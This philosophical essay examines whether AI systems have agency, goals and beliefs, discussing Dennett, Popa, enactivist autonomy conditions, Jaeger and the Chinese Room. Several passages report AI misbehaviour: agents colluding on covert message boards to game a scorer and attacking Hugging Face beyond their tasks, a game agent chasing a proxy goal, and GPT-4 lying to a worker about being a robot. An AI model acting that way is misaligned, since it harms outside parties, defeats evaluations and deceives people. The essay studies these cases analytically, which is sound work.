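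In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not something a system has. They say that attributing agency is inseparable from holding one another accountable. We praise or blame an agent for what it does and recognise that it has rights and duties. Whether something counts as an agent can therefore vary with the observer and the situation. In one experiment they cite, people talked to a chatbot and then answered a questionnaire, in which some treated it as an agent and others did not.

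They found that most definitions of agency in AI research from the 1990s onwards treated it as a property of an individual system and left out accountability. They suggest asking whether users would blame a model for its failures when it can't learn from the blame, or accept a gift from it and feel obliged to give something back. They expect most people to find these questions absurd, and predict that talk of AI agency will become coherent only when people or the law consistently hold such systems to account. They also think companies have a motive to promote such talk, because it can shift blame from the company to the product. They warn that giving AI agents legal personhood would allow "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability for what their products do.

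Timaite and Castelle's account describes well how people come to treat something as an agent. It works less well for cases where people's treatment of something doesn't seem to match the facts. Nobody holds a castaway on a desert island accountable for anything, but he still catches fish on purpose. Timaite and Castelle could reply that we would hold him accountable if we met him. That seems true, but presumably because of what he is like and can do, in which case his agency doesn't consist in our attributing it to him. Conversely, Heider and Simmel's viewers described moving shapes as agents, but this didn't make the shapes agents.

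### The vending machine in Panama

Popa and Searle both assume that what a machine gets from people is not fully its own. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) argues that this assumption would mean our purposes are not fully our own either.

Dennett begins with an American vending machine with a coin-testing device. When a customer inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Occasionally a worthless metal slug puts the device into the same state. The slug affects the device according to the same laws of physics as a quarter does, so accepting the slug is a mistake only because the people who make and own the machine want it to accept quarters.

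Now someone ships the device to Panama without changing anything inside it. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 came from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two apart. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is correct the first time it accepts one, and a US quarter now counts as a slug. If the device reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although someone may soon find a use for it.

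Searle can accept all of this, since he thinks artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett's next example is harder for him to accept. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection, so you build a robot to carry it around. You'll be asleep, so the robot will have to find fuel, anticipate dangers, and bargain with other robots that have similar missions. It will set its own goals based on its task, including projects that take a century. Another robot might even persuade it to give up protecting you.

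On Searle's view, the robot only seems to plan and decide, because its purpose comes from you. Dennett argues that if this origin makes the robot's purposes merely derived, then ours are merely derived too. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Our brains exist because brains like them helped our ancestors' genes persist, much as the robot exists because it helps you persist.

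Dennett accepts this consequence and says that human intentionality is derived but real. He also concludes, more radically, that once we know how a state functions, there is no deeper fact about what it means, whether it belongs to a person or a vending machine. We can reject that conclusion and still accept his point about origins. A woman may want children because natural selection favoured ancestors who wanted them, but she still wants them herself. So a goal can be a system's own even if it came from somewhere else, though this doesn't show that any AI system has goals of its own.

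### How alike are selection and design?

An obvious reply is that natural selection has no purposes, so we can't have borrowed ours from it. Popa similarly says that biologists use natural selection to explain why an organism's traits look designed for a purpose, whereas people really did design AI systems for a purpose.

Dennett himself asks how something literal could depend on something metaphorical. He answers that natural selection favours features for some reasons and not for others, without representing those reasons. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He regards these reasons as the original purposes, from which all later ones derive.

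Many philosophers think natural selection has purposes only in a metaphorical sense. If they are right, a process without goals produced creatures with goals. That doesn't show that a process run by people with goals can't also produce something with goals. To defend Popa's view, someone would need to explain why a maker's purpose prevents the product from having its own.

Dogs are an intermediate case. For centuries farmers bred from the dogs that were good at herding sheep, so a collie's urge to herd comes partly from human design. But when a collie rounds up ducks in a park, the collie wants them in one place and no person does. Popa could say that a dog needs food and safety and that an AI system has no such needs. That difference may be important, but it concerns whether an agent has to be alive, rather than where its goals came from.

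Trained AI systems are also less like vending machines than the word "design" suggests. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, Dennett quotes a nineteenth-century critic who accused Darwin of claiming that one can make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Developers make neural networks largely this way, because the mechanism comes from training rather than from their own plan. Fred Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning from its environment, although it couldn't have any when it was first made. Dennett's objection to this learning requirement, from the previous section, applies here too, but Dretske was willing to make an exception for machines that learn even though he agreed with Searle about ordinary computers.

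Design still differs from natural selection in that developers have a result in mind, compare the system with it, and can retrain the system or switch it off if it falls short. These differences matter a great deal for deciding who controls a system and who should answer for it. It is less clear that they show whose goals the system is pursuing, since parents also compare their children with what they had hoped for, yet we usually regard the children's goals as their own.

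### A goal nobody chose

Popa's second and fourth steps would be in doubt if an AI system pursued a goal that no designer had set. The system would have to keep steering towards some outcome, and change its methods when something got in the way, even though the outcome was of no use to its designers. Popa discusses a case, adapted from Andreas Matthias, in which a Mars rover learns its own ways of exploring and falls into a hole. This wouldn't count, because the rover wasn't trying to fall. Nor would it count if the rover went round a hill to reach a crater that its engineers wanted it to study, because going round the hill would only be a sub-goal of reaching the crater.

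In a hypothetical version of the key game from the previous section, the key is always the only yellow object. The engineers want a program that scores points, but it learns to go to yellow things. They notice nothing wrong until someone adds a yellow vase. The program then walks past the key to the vase, and follows the vase when they move it. None of the engineers wanted a program that chases vases, but they did reward it for going to something yellow.

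"The goal that people set" can therefore mean the result they wanted or the result that their training taught the system to pursue. Popa's argument depends on the first meaning, because she says that the goals belong to the people. Training guarantees only the second. Similarly, natural selection gave people a desire for sex because sex leads to offspring, but people with that desire use contraception to avoid having children.

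### The Hugging Face agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a real and much more complicated case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of LLM agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and used it mainly to work out how to cheat. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

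By the time of the attack, the agents already had a way to produce the answers, so they had little need to steal them. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers and would fail them for cheating. This belief was false, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, says that this was also the most common reason in the agents' chains of thought. Some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

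Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that were already exchanging messages soon joined the attack. The investigators say the agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. The agents joined because they thought the research on cheating would be widely useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to get information for the others.

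These conclusions about motive are limited because a chain of thought may not reveal what produced an agent's behaviour. The investigators also had so much material that they relied on AI systems, which they say are often unreliable, to analyse it. The agents' conduct provides some independent support for the conclusions, because agents that only wanted the answers would have had little reason to continue. The investigation didn't cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* includes, among the questions for a fuller inquiry, whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular runs of reinforcement learning.

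Popa's terms can describe most of what happened. OpenAI gave the agents a test, they tried to pass it, and finding out about the scorer was a sub-goal. But OpenAI ran the test to find out what its models could do, and an agent that passes by cheating defeats that purpose. The agents pursued passing, which was a stand-in for what OpenAI wanted, just as yellow was a stand-in for what the engineers wanted in the key game.

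Some agents sacrificed their own runs to do experiments. These experiments are harder to treat as sub-goals, since an agent that ruins its own run is not trying to pass. Some of these agents had little budget left, or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. That does not explain why they helped at all. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, so training may have rewarded them for cooperating, but the investigators did not examine this.

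The incident also raises a difficulty for the proposal that meaning depends on deployment. To explain the attack, we have to say that the agents misrepresented the scorer. Yet nobody designed, deployed or used them to investigate the scorer, so it is unclear how any of their states could have the function of carrying information about it. A defender of *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* could answer that the same parts of the network get their functions from legitimate work they also help with, such as understanding how a customer's software behaves. But the meaning of the states would then depend on the work people wanted, even when we use those states to explain behaviour that nobody wanted.

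### What Popa could say

Popa discusses unintended behaviour in another case from Matthias, in which a robot toy learns to run around the flat and injures the child it is supposed to entertain. She says that the toy acted in line with its goal but broke another norm, safety, which its designers should have taken into account. She adds that since nobody can foresee everything a learning machine will do, the designers should correct the design when they discover such problems. She could likewise say that OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test that people had given them, and broke norms that their training had failed to instil.

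She could rightly add that we need to refer to human goals even to say that something went wrong. But the standard people judge a system by need not be the goal the system is pursuing. A collie that chases cars is a bad sheepdog by the farmer's standard, but it is still pursuing the cars.

Popa also has to explain whether the agents were still agents while they were misbehaving. If an AI system is an agent only because it follows goals that people supply, it should stop being an agent when it stops serving those goals. That would be an odd thing to say about the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents planned, divided up work and changed their methods when something failed. Her best answer may be that human goals explain why the system exists and how it generally behaves, and that not everything it does has to serve them. This avoids the odd result but makes the system's agency depend much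 less on people. They would be responsible for the system's having goals, much as parents are responsible for a child's existence, but some of the goals could still be the system's own.

### Borrowed goals and blame

The last step in Popa's argument, from dependent goals to the absence of moral responsibility, is questionable even if all the earlier ones are correct, because the source of a goal doesn't determine whether someone is responsible for pursuing it. A contract killer gets his target from a client, and we blame him as well as the client. A cat hunts for its own ends, but we don't blame it for killing a bird. The killer is guilty, it seems, because he could have understood what was wrong with the job and turned it down.

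Popa could rest her conclusion on an ability of this kind. She says that the ability to set goals is specifically human and that a machine can only follow them. She would then have to show that AI systems cannot assess and reject the goals people give them. One of OpenAI's agents appears to have done something like this. It decided not to take part in the attack and described what another agent was doing as malicious, according to a passage that a commenter quotes beneath *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong. A single refusal is weak evidence of moral understanding, because a model may have learned to produce such refusals without understanding what makes them right.

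Popa's practical concern is what Matthias called the responsibility gap. If a machine learns behaviour that nobody programmed or could have controlled, there may seem to be no one we can fairly blame. She supposes that the mental-health program wrongly concludes that a patient is better and recommends nothing further, and the patient then falls ill again. Popa says that the program has failed at its task, and that we should look at how people designed and trained it, who approved it, and whether a doctor should have considered it suitable for this patient. She thinks several people may share the responsibility.

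We can follow this advice without deciding whether the program has goals of its own. A dog's owner may have to pay for the damage when it bites someone, and an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence, even though the dog and the employee are both agents. Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholars who think this kind of liability could cover AI agents. A company can still owe compensation even if it is right that "the agent did it".

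## Must an agent be alive or sustain itself?

Some philosophers and biologists think a system has its own goals only if it must act to keep itself going, because otherwise nothing can go well or badly for it. They conclude that AI systems have no goals of their own. This argument depends on whether the system has anything at stake, while Popa's question was who chose the goal. A dog that stops eating will die, but an LLM agent that stops working on its task comes to no harm, and its developers can start it again next week from the same weights.

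### Two kinds of autonomy

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can do its job without someone steering it. *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo 2007) calls this behavioural autonomy, roughly the ability to cope with one's surroundings without outside help. It distinguishes this from constitutive autonomy, which a system has if it produces and maintains the parts and boundary that make it the system it is. A self-driving car has only behavioural autonomy, since it can cross a city unaided but doesn't make or mend its own engine. A yeast cell can't swim or crawl, but it has constitutive autonomy because it constantly rebuilds itself out of what it absorbs. Froese and colleagues observe that people who think of autonomy as behaviour tend to play down the differences between artificial and biological agents, while people who think of it as self-production and self-maintenance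 treat the differences as absolute.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how a cell maintains itself. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into working enzymes and membranes only if the chemistry inside the cell is right. The membrane keeps the chemistry right by controlling what enters and leaves, and the enzymes keep the metabolism running. If one of these processes stops, the others soon fail. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. A candle flame, like a cell, needs a constant supply of fuel, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't make the wick that holds it in place.

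The idea that self-production gives an organism goals came later. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces it to a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela, who were inspired by the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas argued that an organism, unlike a stone, has to keep acting to stay in existence, so existing is already a goal for it.

### Three conditions

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned this idea into three conditions. Popa used them for her notion of minimal agency, but she let people supply the norm, which the original conditions do not allow.

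- **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of its interactions with those surroundings.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates its interactions by norms that its own organisation generates or sustains.

They regard each condition as necessary and the three together as sufficient.

**Individuality** excludes things that count as one only because somebody finds it convenient to group their parts, as with a desk, a lamp and a computer that make up a workplace. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer, the observer would also have to be an agent with a boundary, which would depend on another observer, and so on. A bacterium avoids this regress because its own chemistry produces its membrane. A robot vacuum cleaner has a casing, but a factory made it and the robot does nothing to maintain it.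 With an LLM agent, it is hard even to say what the individual would be. It might be the network, the text it is processing, or the hardware, and none of these produces or repairs itself.

**Interactional asymmetry** turned out to be harder to define. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. One might look for statistical signs that the agent is driving events, but someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the idea that an agent changes the terms on which it interacts with its environment. They express this in three equations, which one can write as:

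dS/dt = F(S, E), dE/dt = G(S, E), Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E is that of the environment. The first two equations say that each affects the other, which is true of any two things in contact. F and G also depend on background conditions, and p stands for some of these. In the third equation, the system sometimes changes p by itself. The diver does this by jumping, which replaces standing on rock with falling through air, and gravity causes the rest of the motion.

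A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar around it is increasing, so it drifts towards the sugar. Here p could be how often it tumbles. The vacuum cleaner seems to do something similar when it turns away from a wall, as does the LLM agent when it opens a folder, which changes what it will read next. On its own, this condition doesn't clearly exclude either machine.

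**Normativity** excludes the tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease. The patient is an individual and the source of the movement, but the movement isn't aimed at anything. A norm must also be possible to violate, so the law of gravity isn't a norm for a planet, which can't fail to obey it. A bacterium can fail to find sugar, and if it keeps failing, it falls apart. Barandiaran and colleagues think this precariousness is why there is something the bacterium *ought* to do for its own sake.

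When the vacuum cleaner misses a patch of floor, it fails only by its owner's standard. Running out of battery is closer to a failure for the vacuum cleaner itself, because it returns to its charger when the battery is low and stops working if it doesn't get there. But it can sit in a cupboard with a flat battery for a year and work perfectly when someone charges it. The LLM agent has even less at stake. Its task comes from a user, its training reward came from a developer, and its weights stay the same whether or not it finds the sales figures.

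In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) argues that AI systems do meet all three conditions, because their hardware or software distinguishes them from their surroundings, they use computing resources to affect those surroundings, and they trivially pursue goals such as minimising error. But his versions of the conditions are much weaker than the originals. Using resources is close to the energy test that the gliding bird example was meant to refute. Longin also reports that the norms have to come from the system, yet people programmed the goals in his examples. He then objects that the conditions admit every kind of AI system, but this is true only on his reading.

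### A library that talks

In *Transforming Agency* (2024, since updated to cover newer systems), Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that LLMs completely fail two of the three conditions, individuality and normativity, and fail the third, interactional asymmetry, in part. They compare a chatbot to something that rolls downhill after a push from the prompt. Tools and memory let it partly reshape the slope, so an LLM agent comes closer to being the source of what it does, but it still has no self to maintain and no norms of its own.

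Barandiaran and Almendros argue that LLMs lack norms because they can find errors in their earlier answers when someone asks, but never notice them otherwise. This is weak evidence, since the same paper describes "reasoning" models that are trained to check their own work, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face changed their methods without being told to when something failed. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the checking comes from training and that an uncorrected error still does the model no harm. That is a better argument, but it no longer depends on LLMs being unable to do something.

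They also describe what LLMs are, if not agents. They distinguish an action, whose purpose belongs to whoever performs it, from an operation, whose purpose someone else defines. Translating a letter is an action for a human translator but an operation for an LLM. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", because it lets people converse with an enormous body of human writing. People wrote those texts with purposes, so the model's output has the structure of purposeful speech, and further training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. The conversation also depends on the user treating the program as a partner, much as we might imagine talking with an absent friend. Floridi described AI as agency without intelligence, but they would rather call it collective intelligence without agency.

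The library comparison suits a chatbot better than an LLM agent, because a library does nothing until someone uses it, while OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being asked to. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of genuine autonomy might be a safety feature, since a system that can create its own norms might also revolt. If they are right that LLMs lack this autonomy, the Hugging Face attack shows that the protection is limited, because the agents broke other people's norms without having any of their own, in their sense of the term.

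### Algorithmic mimicry

Jaeger reaches a similar conclusion and states it more strongly. He wants people to stop using the term "AI agent" and to call the whole field "algorithmic mimicry". In his view, an algorithm always acts on behalf of a living agent or doesn't act at all. He thinks LLMs can imitate what agents do, but that making them larger won't turn them into agents, because agency depends on how a system is organised.

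Besides self-production, he points to the separation of hardware and software. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines, and a program can be stored, erased and reloaded without affecting how well it works. A cell has no such separation. Its genes code for the enzymes that read and copy them, so the "software" builds the "hardware" that runs it.

He also argues that organisms live in a large world and algorithms in a small one. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and a creature has to work out which of its problems matter. An algorithm's world, he says, consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on. Everything in that world is well defined, nothing is hidden, and one thing matters more than another only if a person has specified that it does.

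This is a fair description of a chess program. It doesn't fit an LLM agent that has to open a folder to find out what is in it, or OpenAI's agents, which were wrong about the scorer. Jaeger could reply that everything still reaches the model as tokens, in a format that people chose. But a fixed format doesn't mean that the content is known in advance, and everything we learn about the world likewise reaches our brains as nerve impulses. Jaeger also predicted in 2023 that algorithms would keep relying on people to mediate their effects on the world, but LLM agents now run commands on other people's computers without a person approving each one.

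Calling an LLM agent's behaviour mimicry doesn't settle the question either. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess. To call the behaviour mimicry is to assume that simulated agency, like a simulated storm, isn't the real thing. Jaeger assumes this because he holds that agents make and maintain themselves, so his case rests mainly on that claim.

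### Whose mistake is it?

Suppose an experimenter adds a chemical to the water that sets off a bacterium's sugar receptors but can't feed it. The bacterium swims towards the chemical and starves. Something has gone wrong for the bacterium. When Dennett's vending machine accepts a metal slug, something has gone wrong only for the machine's owner. Suppose an LLM agent represents the sales figures as being in a folder that is actually empty. The person who wanted the figures is worse off, but it is hard to see how the agent is.

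This suggests an argument that AI systems have no beliefs:

1. A belief can be mistaken.
2. For a state to be a mistake, there must be a standard that it fails to meet.
3. If the belief is the system's own, the standard must be the system's own too.
4. A system has standards of its own only if things can go well or badly for it.
5. Nothing can go well or badly for present AI systems.
6. Present AI systems therefore have no beliefs of their own.

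Barandiaran and colleagues don't argue this, because their account of minimal agency doesn't involve beliefs. Jaeger comes closer to arguing it. He holds that symbols have meaning only because of living agents, and that whatever an LLM learns from its training text has no real meaning outside the model's digital world.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. It is plausible if "standard" means what is good for the system, but the standard for a belief is truth, and a false belief can be harmless or even useful. A rabbit that bolts at every shadow is usually wrong about there being a fox, but it lives longer because it bolts. If survival set the standard, its false alarms wouldn't be mistakes. Someone who thinks Jupiter has exactly twelve moons is also mistaken, though the error may never affect her.

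A defender can reply that survival explains why the rabbit can detect foxes at all. Its states are about foxes because tracking foxes generally helps rabbits, even if each false alarm does no harm. But this reply makes it easier for an LLM to qualify. A model rewarded in training for finding files may have states about file locations because tracking those locations generally led to reward. The defender would have to add that reward doesn't count because it never mattered to the model.

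Saying that the agent with the empty folder made a mistake could mean that it misrepresented where the figures were and so failed to reach the outcome it was steering towards, or it could mean that this was bad for the agent. Acting on a belief, as defined at the start, requires representations that guide what a system does, given its goals, but it doesn't require that failure be bad for the system. Someone who thinks that a system can't have goals unless something is at stake for it will object that this only moves the problem to whether the system has goals. They would be right that the fourth step then depends on the general case for self-maintenance.

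### Hunger strikes and habits

The most familiar objection to that case is that people sometimes act against their own survival. A hunger striker refuses food on purpose, and her refusal is a clear example of action. If all of an agent's norms came from keeping itself alive, her refusal would be a malfunction.

Jaeger says in a footnote that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so for the benefit of their offspring, their relatives or other members of their species, which evolutionary theory can explain. He accepts that human suicide is an exception but notes that it takes considerable effort to overcome the instinct to survive. This may explain why such behaviour is rare and how some of it evolved, but it doesn't explain how the hunger striker can have a goal that conflicts with the one he thinks her goals derive from.

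Barandiaran and colleagues have a better answer, because they don't think every norm is about biological survival. Habits can form a network in which each supports the others, and this network can also sustain itself or break down. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher and so struggles to write a good paper. His goals come from an identity that he maintains by acting on it. The hunger striker could similarly be preserving herself as a campaigner while harming her body.

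This makes the view more plausible but also less precise. A smoker's habit sustains itself, yet he may badly want to be rid of it. If keeping up the habit counts as a norm of his own, the theory implies that he has a goal he rejects. If it doesn't, we need something besides self-maintenance to determine which patterns are really his. People also do things on a whim, like doodling in a meeting, that don't seem to maintain anything.

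It also means an agent need not be alive. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions don't mention life, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Since a network of habits can qualify as an agent, we have to ask whether an AI system contains anything like one. An LLM has stable tendencies, but its weights preserve them whether or not it uses them, whereas a person who stops speaking French gradually loses it.

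### A machine that repairs itself

Someone could also try to meet the conditions by building a robot that finds its own fuel, makes its own spare parts, and breaks down for good if it stops doing either. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept such a robot as an agent. Their full definition requires a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also regulate its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep it going. The definition doesn't mention cells, and the robot could meet it even if engineers had built it for their own purposes. In a footnote, they say that an agent may depend heavily on others for its origin and development. On their view, Dennett's survival robot could therefore have goals of its own if it really maintained itself, but Popa would deny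 this.

Jaeger is much more sceptical. He accepts that a program can simulate self-production, and researchers have known how to do this in simple artificial worlds for decades. But a simulated cell doesn't have to do any work to keep existing, because the computer runs it regardless. He thinks that to be an agent, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals, and we have neither the materials nor the computer architecture for that. If anyone creates artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

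He may be right about how difficult this is, though that wouldn't make it impossible. It is less clear that being able to reload a program makes it so different from a living thing. Laboratories keep bacteria frozen for years and then revive them. Frozen bacteria do nothing to maintain themselves, but we don't conclude that they weren't agents before they were frozen. The important difference is that an active bacterium has to work to stay intact, and a running LLM doesn't.

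Suppose engineers gave the robot vacuum cleaner a workshop where it could replace its worn parts. It would clean the floor exactly as before, using the same map, so it seems strange that, on this view, the workshop could turn its cleaning from an operation into an action. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that only the trips to the workshop are actions, because cleaning does nothing to maintain the robot. But if the owner supplied spare parts only when the floor was clean, cleaning would help keep the robot going. The same movements would then become actions because of the owner's arrangement.

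### Where agency came from

Even if every natural agent maintains itself, this might only reflect how agency arose. The first devices that formed images were eyes, and animals have eyes because seeing helped their ancestors survive. A camera also forms images, but it has no need to survive. Similarly, a system could be an agent without maintaining itself.

Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that their conditions concern how a system is organised now. A bacterium that formed by chance a moment ago would meet them immediately, whereas Butlin's swampman has to acquire a history before he is an agent. But the objection can be made without appealing to history. Living things need to sustain themselves, and many can also steer flexibly towards an outcome. In evolution, flexible steering served self-maintenance, so until recently we rarely saw it in anything that didn't sustain itself. AI systems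 now seem to steer flexibly without sustaining themselves, so we have to decide which of the two we meant by agency.

The examples in *Defining Agency* don't help us decide. To show what the three conditions exclude, the paper lists gas in a container, a cell that takes in water passively, a person with a tremor, and a kitten being warmed by its mother. None of these is steering towards anything, so Butlin's account would exclude them too. To show that agency also requires self-maintenance, the paper would need an example of a system that pursues an outcome flexibly, doesn't maintain itself, and is clearly not an agent. The obvious candidates are robots and computer programs, but people disagree about whether they are agents.

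A patient on life support comes close to being an agent that doesn't sustain itself. Machines feed her and breathe for her, and nothing she does affects whether she lives, but she can still act, for example by dictating a letter to her son. Dictating may count as an action because she knows what she wants to say and controls her words accordingly. If that is enough, an agent doesn't need to sustain itself. Or it may count because she cares whether the letter reaches him. Someone who prefers this second explanation can give up the comparison with bacteria and still doubt that an LLM agent acts, since it is far from clear that an LLM cares about anything.

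## Must an agent understand what it does and have reasons for it?

The patient who dictates a letter to her son understands the words and could tell us why she wants to send it. Some philosophers think her dictation is an action because of this, and that a machine that produced the same letter without understanding it would not be acting. *Creativity, Agency, and AI* (Helliwell, 2024) sets out the general argument that agency is the capacity for intentional action, that intentional action seems to require mental states, and that it is hard to see how a machine could have any. Helliwell doubts that the argument is as straightforward as it looks.

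### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that computers understand nothing. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape in the rulebook to find which ones to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running the same rules as a program would have nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

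It takes two more steps to reach a conclusion about action:

1. A system that only runs a program understands nothing.
2. If a system understands nothing, it has no reasons for doing one thing rather than another.
3. To act is to do something for a reason.
4. A system that only runs a program therefore does not act.

The man in the room does act, however. Suppose someone asks in Chinese where the sales figures are, and he passes back characters that mean "in the blue folder". He copies out the characters on purpose, because he is following the rulebook, but he doesn't intentionally say anything about a folder. He is like Davidson's man who turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Searle could answer that the man has a reason for copying only because he understands the English rulebook, whereas a computer doesn't understand even its program. But a dog understands no language and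 still digs for a bone on purpose. "Understanding" in the argument therefore has to mean something broader than knowing a language: having states that are about things in their own right.

Searle thinks that brains produce such states and that programs alone cannot. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes his claim that they are "realized in the neurophysiology of the brain". The Chinese Room argument doesn't establish this. Early critics replied that the whole system, including the man, the rulebook and the boxes, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. He would indeed not understand it, but that doesn't obviously show that the system he would be running wouldn't, and the critics were asking about the system.

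*Large Language Models* (2023) makes the more sweeping reply that we have no access to "real" understanding in other people either, and that we ascribe mental states to them mainly because it helps us predict what they will do. Searle can accept that we never observe another person's understanding directly, but we know that other people have brains like our own. That similarity gives us a reason to credit them with understanding, and we don't have that reason for an LLM.

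### Asking a machine "Why?"

Anscombe's test is whether the agent can answer the question "Why?" from what she called practical knowledge. The test doesn't mention brains. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney (2025) give the example of a man who moves his pencil to draw a robot, and draws the robot to express his enthusiasm for working with AI. They use the philosopher John Schwenkler's summary of practical knowledge, which requires the man to know that he is drawing, to know it without observing himself, and to be able to explain why he is doing it without relying on observation.

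An LLM agent can give answers of the right form. If a user asks why it opened a folder, it may say that it was looking for last year's sales total, which the user had asked for. The difficulty is how it knows why it acted. Its earlier commands are part of its input, so it can read what it did. Another company's model could read the same record and give the same explanation, much as we explain a stranger's behaviour by watching him. The agent might well also explain a command it had never produced if someone inserted one into the record.

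When an LLM agent answers, it can draw on the earlier text and also on the activations it computed for that text, including those that led to the command. But a copy of the same model that only read the record would compute the same activations, so they don't let the agent know that *it* opened the folder.

Sometimes, though, a model explains an action before taking it. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked if it was a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. GPT-4 wrote the explanation before it lied, so it couldn't have based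 the explanation on observing the lie. In this respect it resembled someone who decides what to do and then does it. We would need experiments to tell whether the written reason led to the lie or only preceded it.

Anscombe allowed that a creature can have intentions without being able to report them. We can ask why a cat is crouching and answer that it is stalking a bird, although the cat can't tell us so. If she is right, an LLM agent's poor knowledge of its own actions isn't enough to show that it has no intentions. It may show that the agent can't act intentionally in the way adult humans can.

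Zhang and Varshney make the stronger claim that an AI system's explanations only simulate giving reasons, however good they become. They contrast AI with a sailor who hauls on a rope in a storm without knowing the captain's whole plan. The sailor can explain his action by what the crew is doing together, and he leaves the rest of the explanation to the captain. Zhang and Varshney think an AI system cannot grasp a shared aim or recognise another person as a conscious being. They therefore deny that an LLM agent is in a similar position, though it seems to be when it opens a folder because the user wants the figures. They worry mainly about the effect on people. If the man has an AI tool shade the robot's arm, he may be able to say only that the AI did it that way. On their view, nobody can then answer the question "Why?", so nobody shaded the arm like that on purpose.

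### Things that are up to an agent

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), Maud van Lier defines an agent as something that things can be "up to", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Helen Steward. For example, it is up to a cat whether to scratch the sofa, but not whether to shed hair. Steward holds that animals settle for themselves matters such as when to eat and which route to take, within limits set by their bodies and surroundings, and that they could have acted differently. She infers that the world is not fully determined. Van Lier avoids that commitment by calling something an agent if things at least *appear* to be up to it.

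She borrows Edmund Husserl's term "indeterminate determinability" to describe this appearance. If we know a man's character, we can roughly predict how he will react to a parking fine, but not exactly, because his reaction also depends on everything that has happened to him. Van Lier herself notes that an LLM seems to fit this description too easily, since the software picks each token partly at random from probabilities that the network has learned. She also asks whether anything can be up to a system that can't decline to respond or start without a prompt. The randomness gives us little reason to think so, because nothing is up to a die, even though we can predict how often it will land on six but not the next throw.

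Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, therefore require that what an agent does depend on its own past. They name three factors that shape an agent's behaviour:

- its **accessible history**, which is what it has itself learned and achieved;
- its **adaptive repertoire**, which is the range of things it can do and can learn to do in new ways;
- its **environment**.

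The agent's actions change these factors, which in turn affect what it does next. It must also develop goals beyond the ones it started with. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack things open with a stone to get food may start trying to crack whatever it finds.

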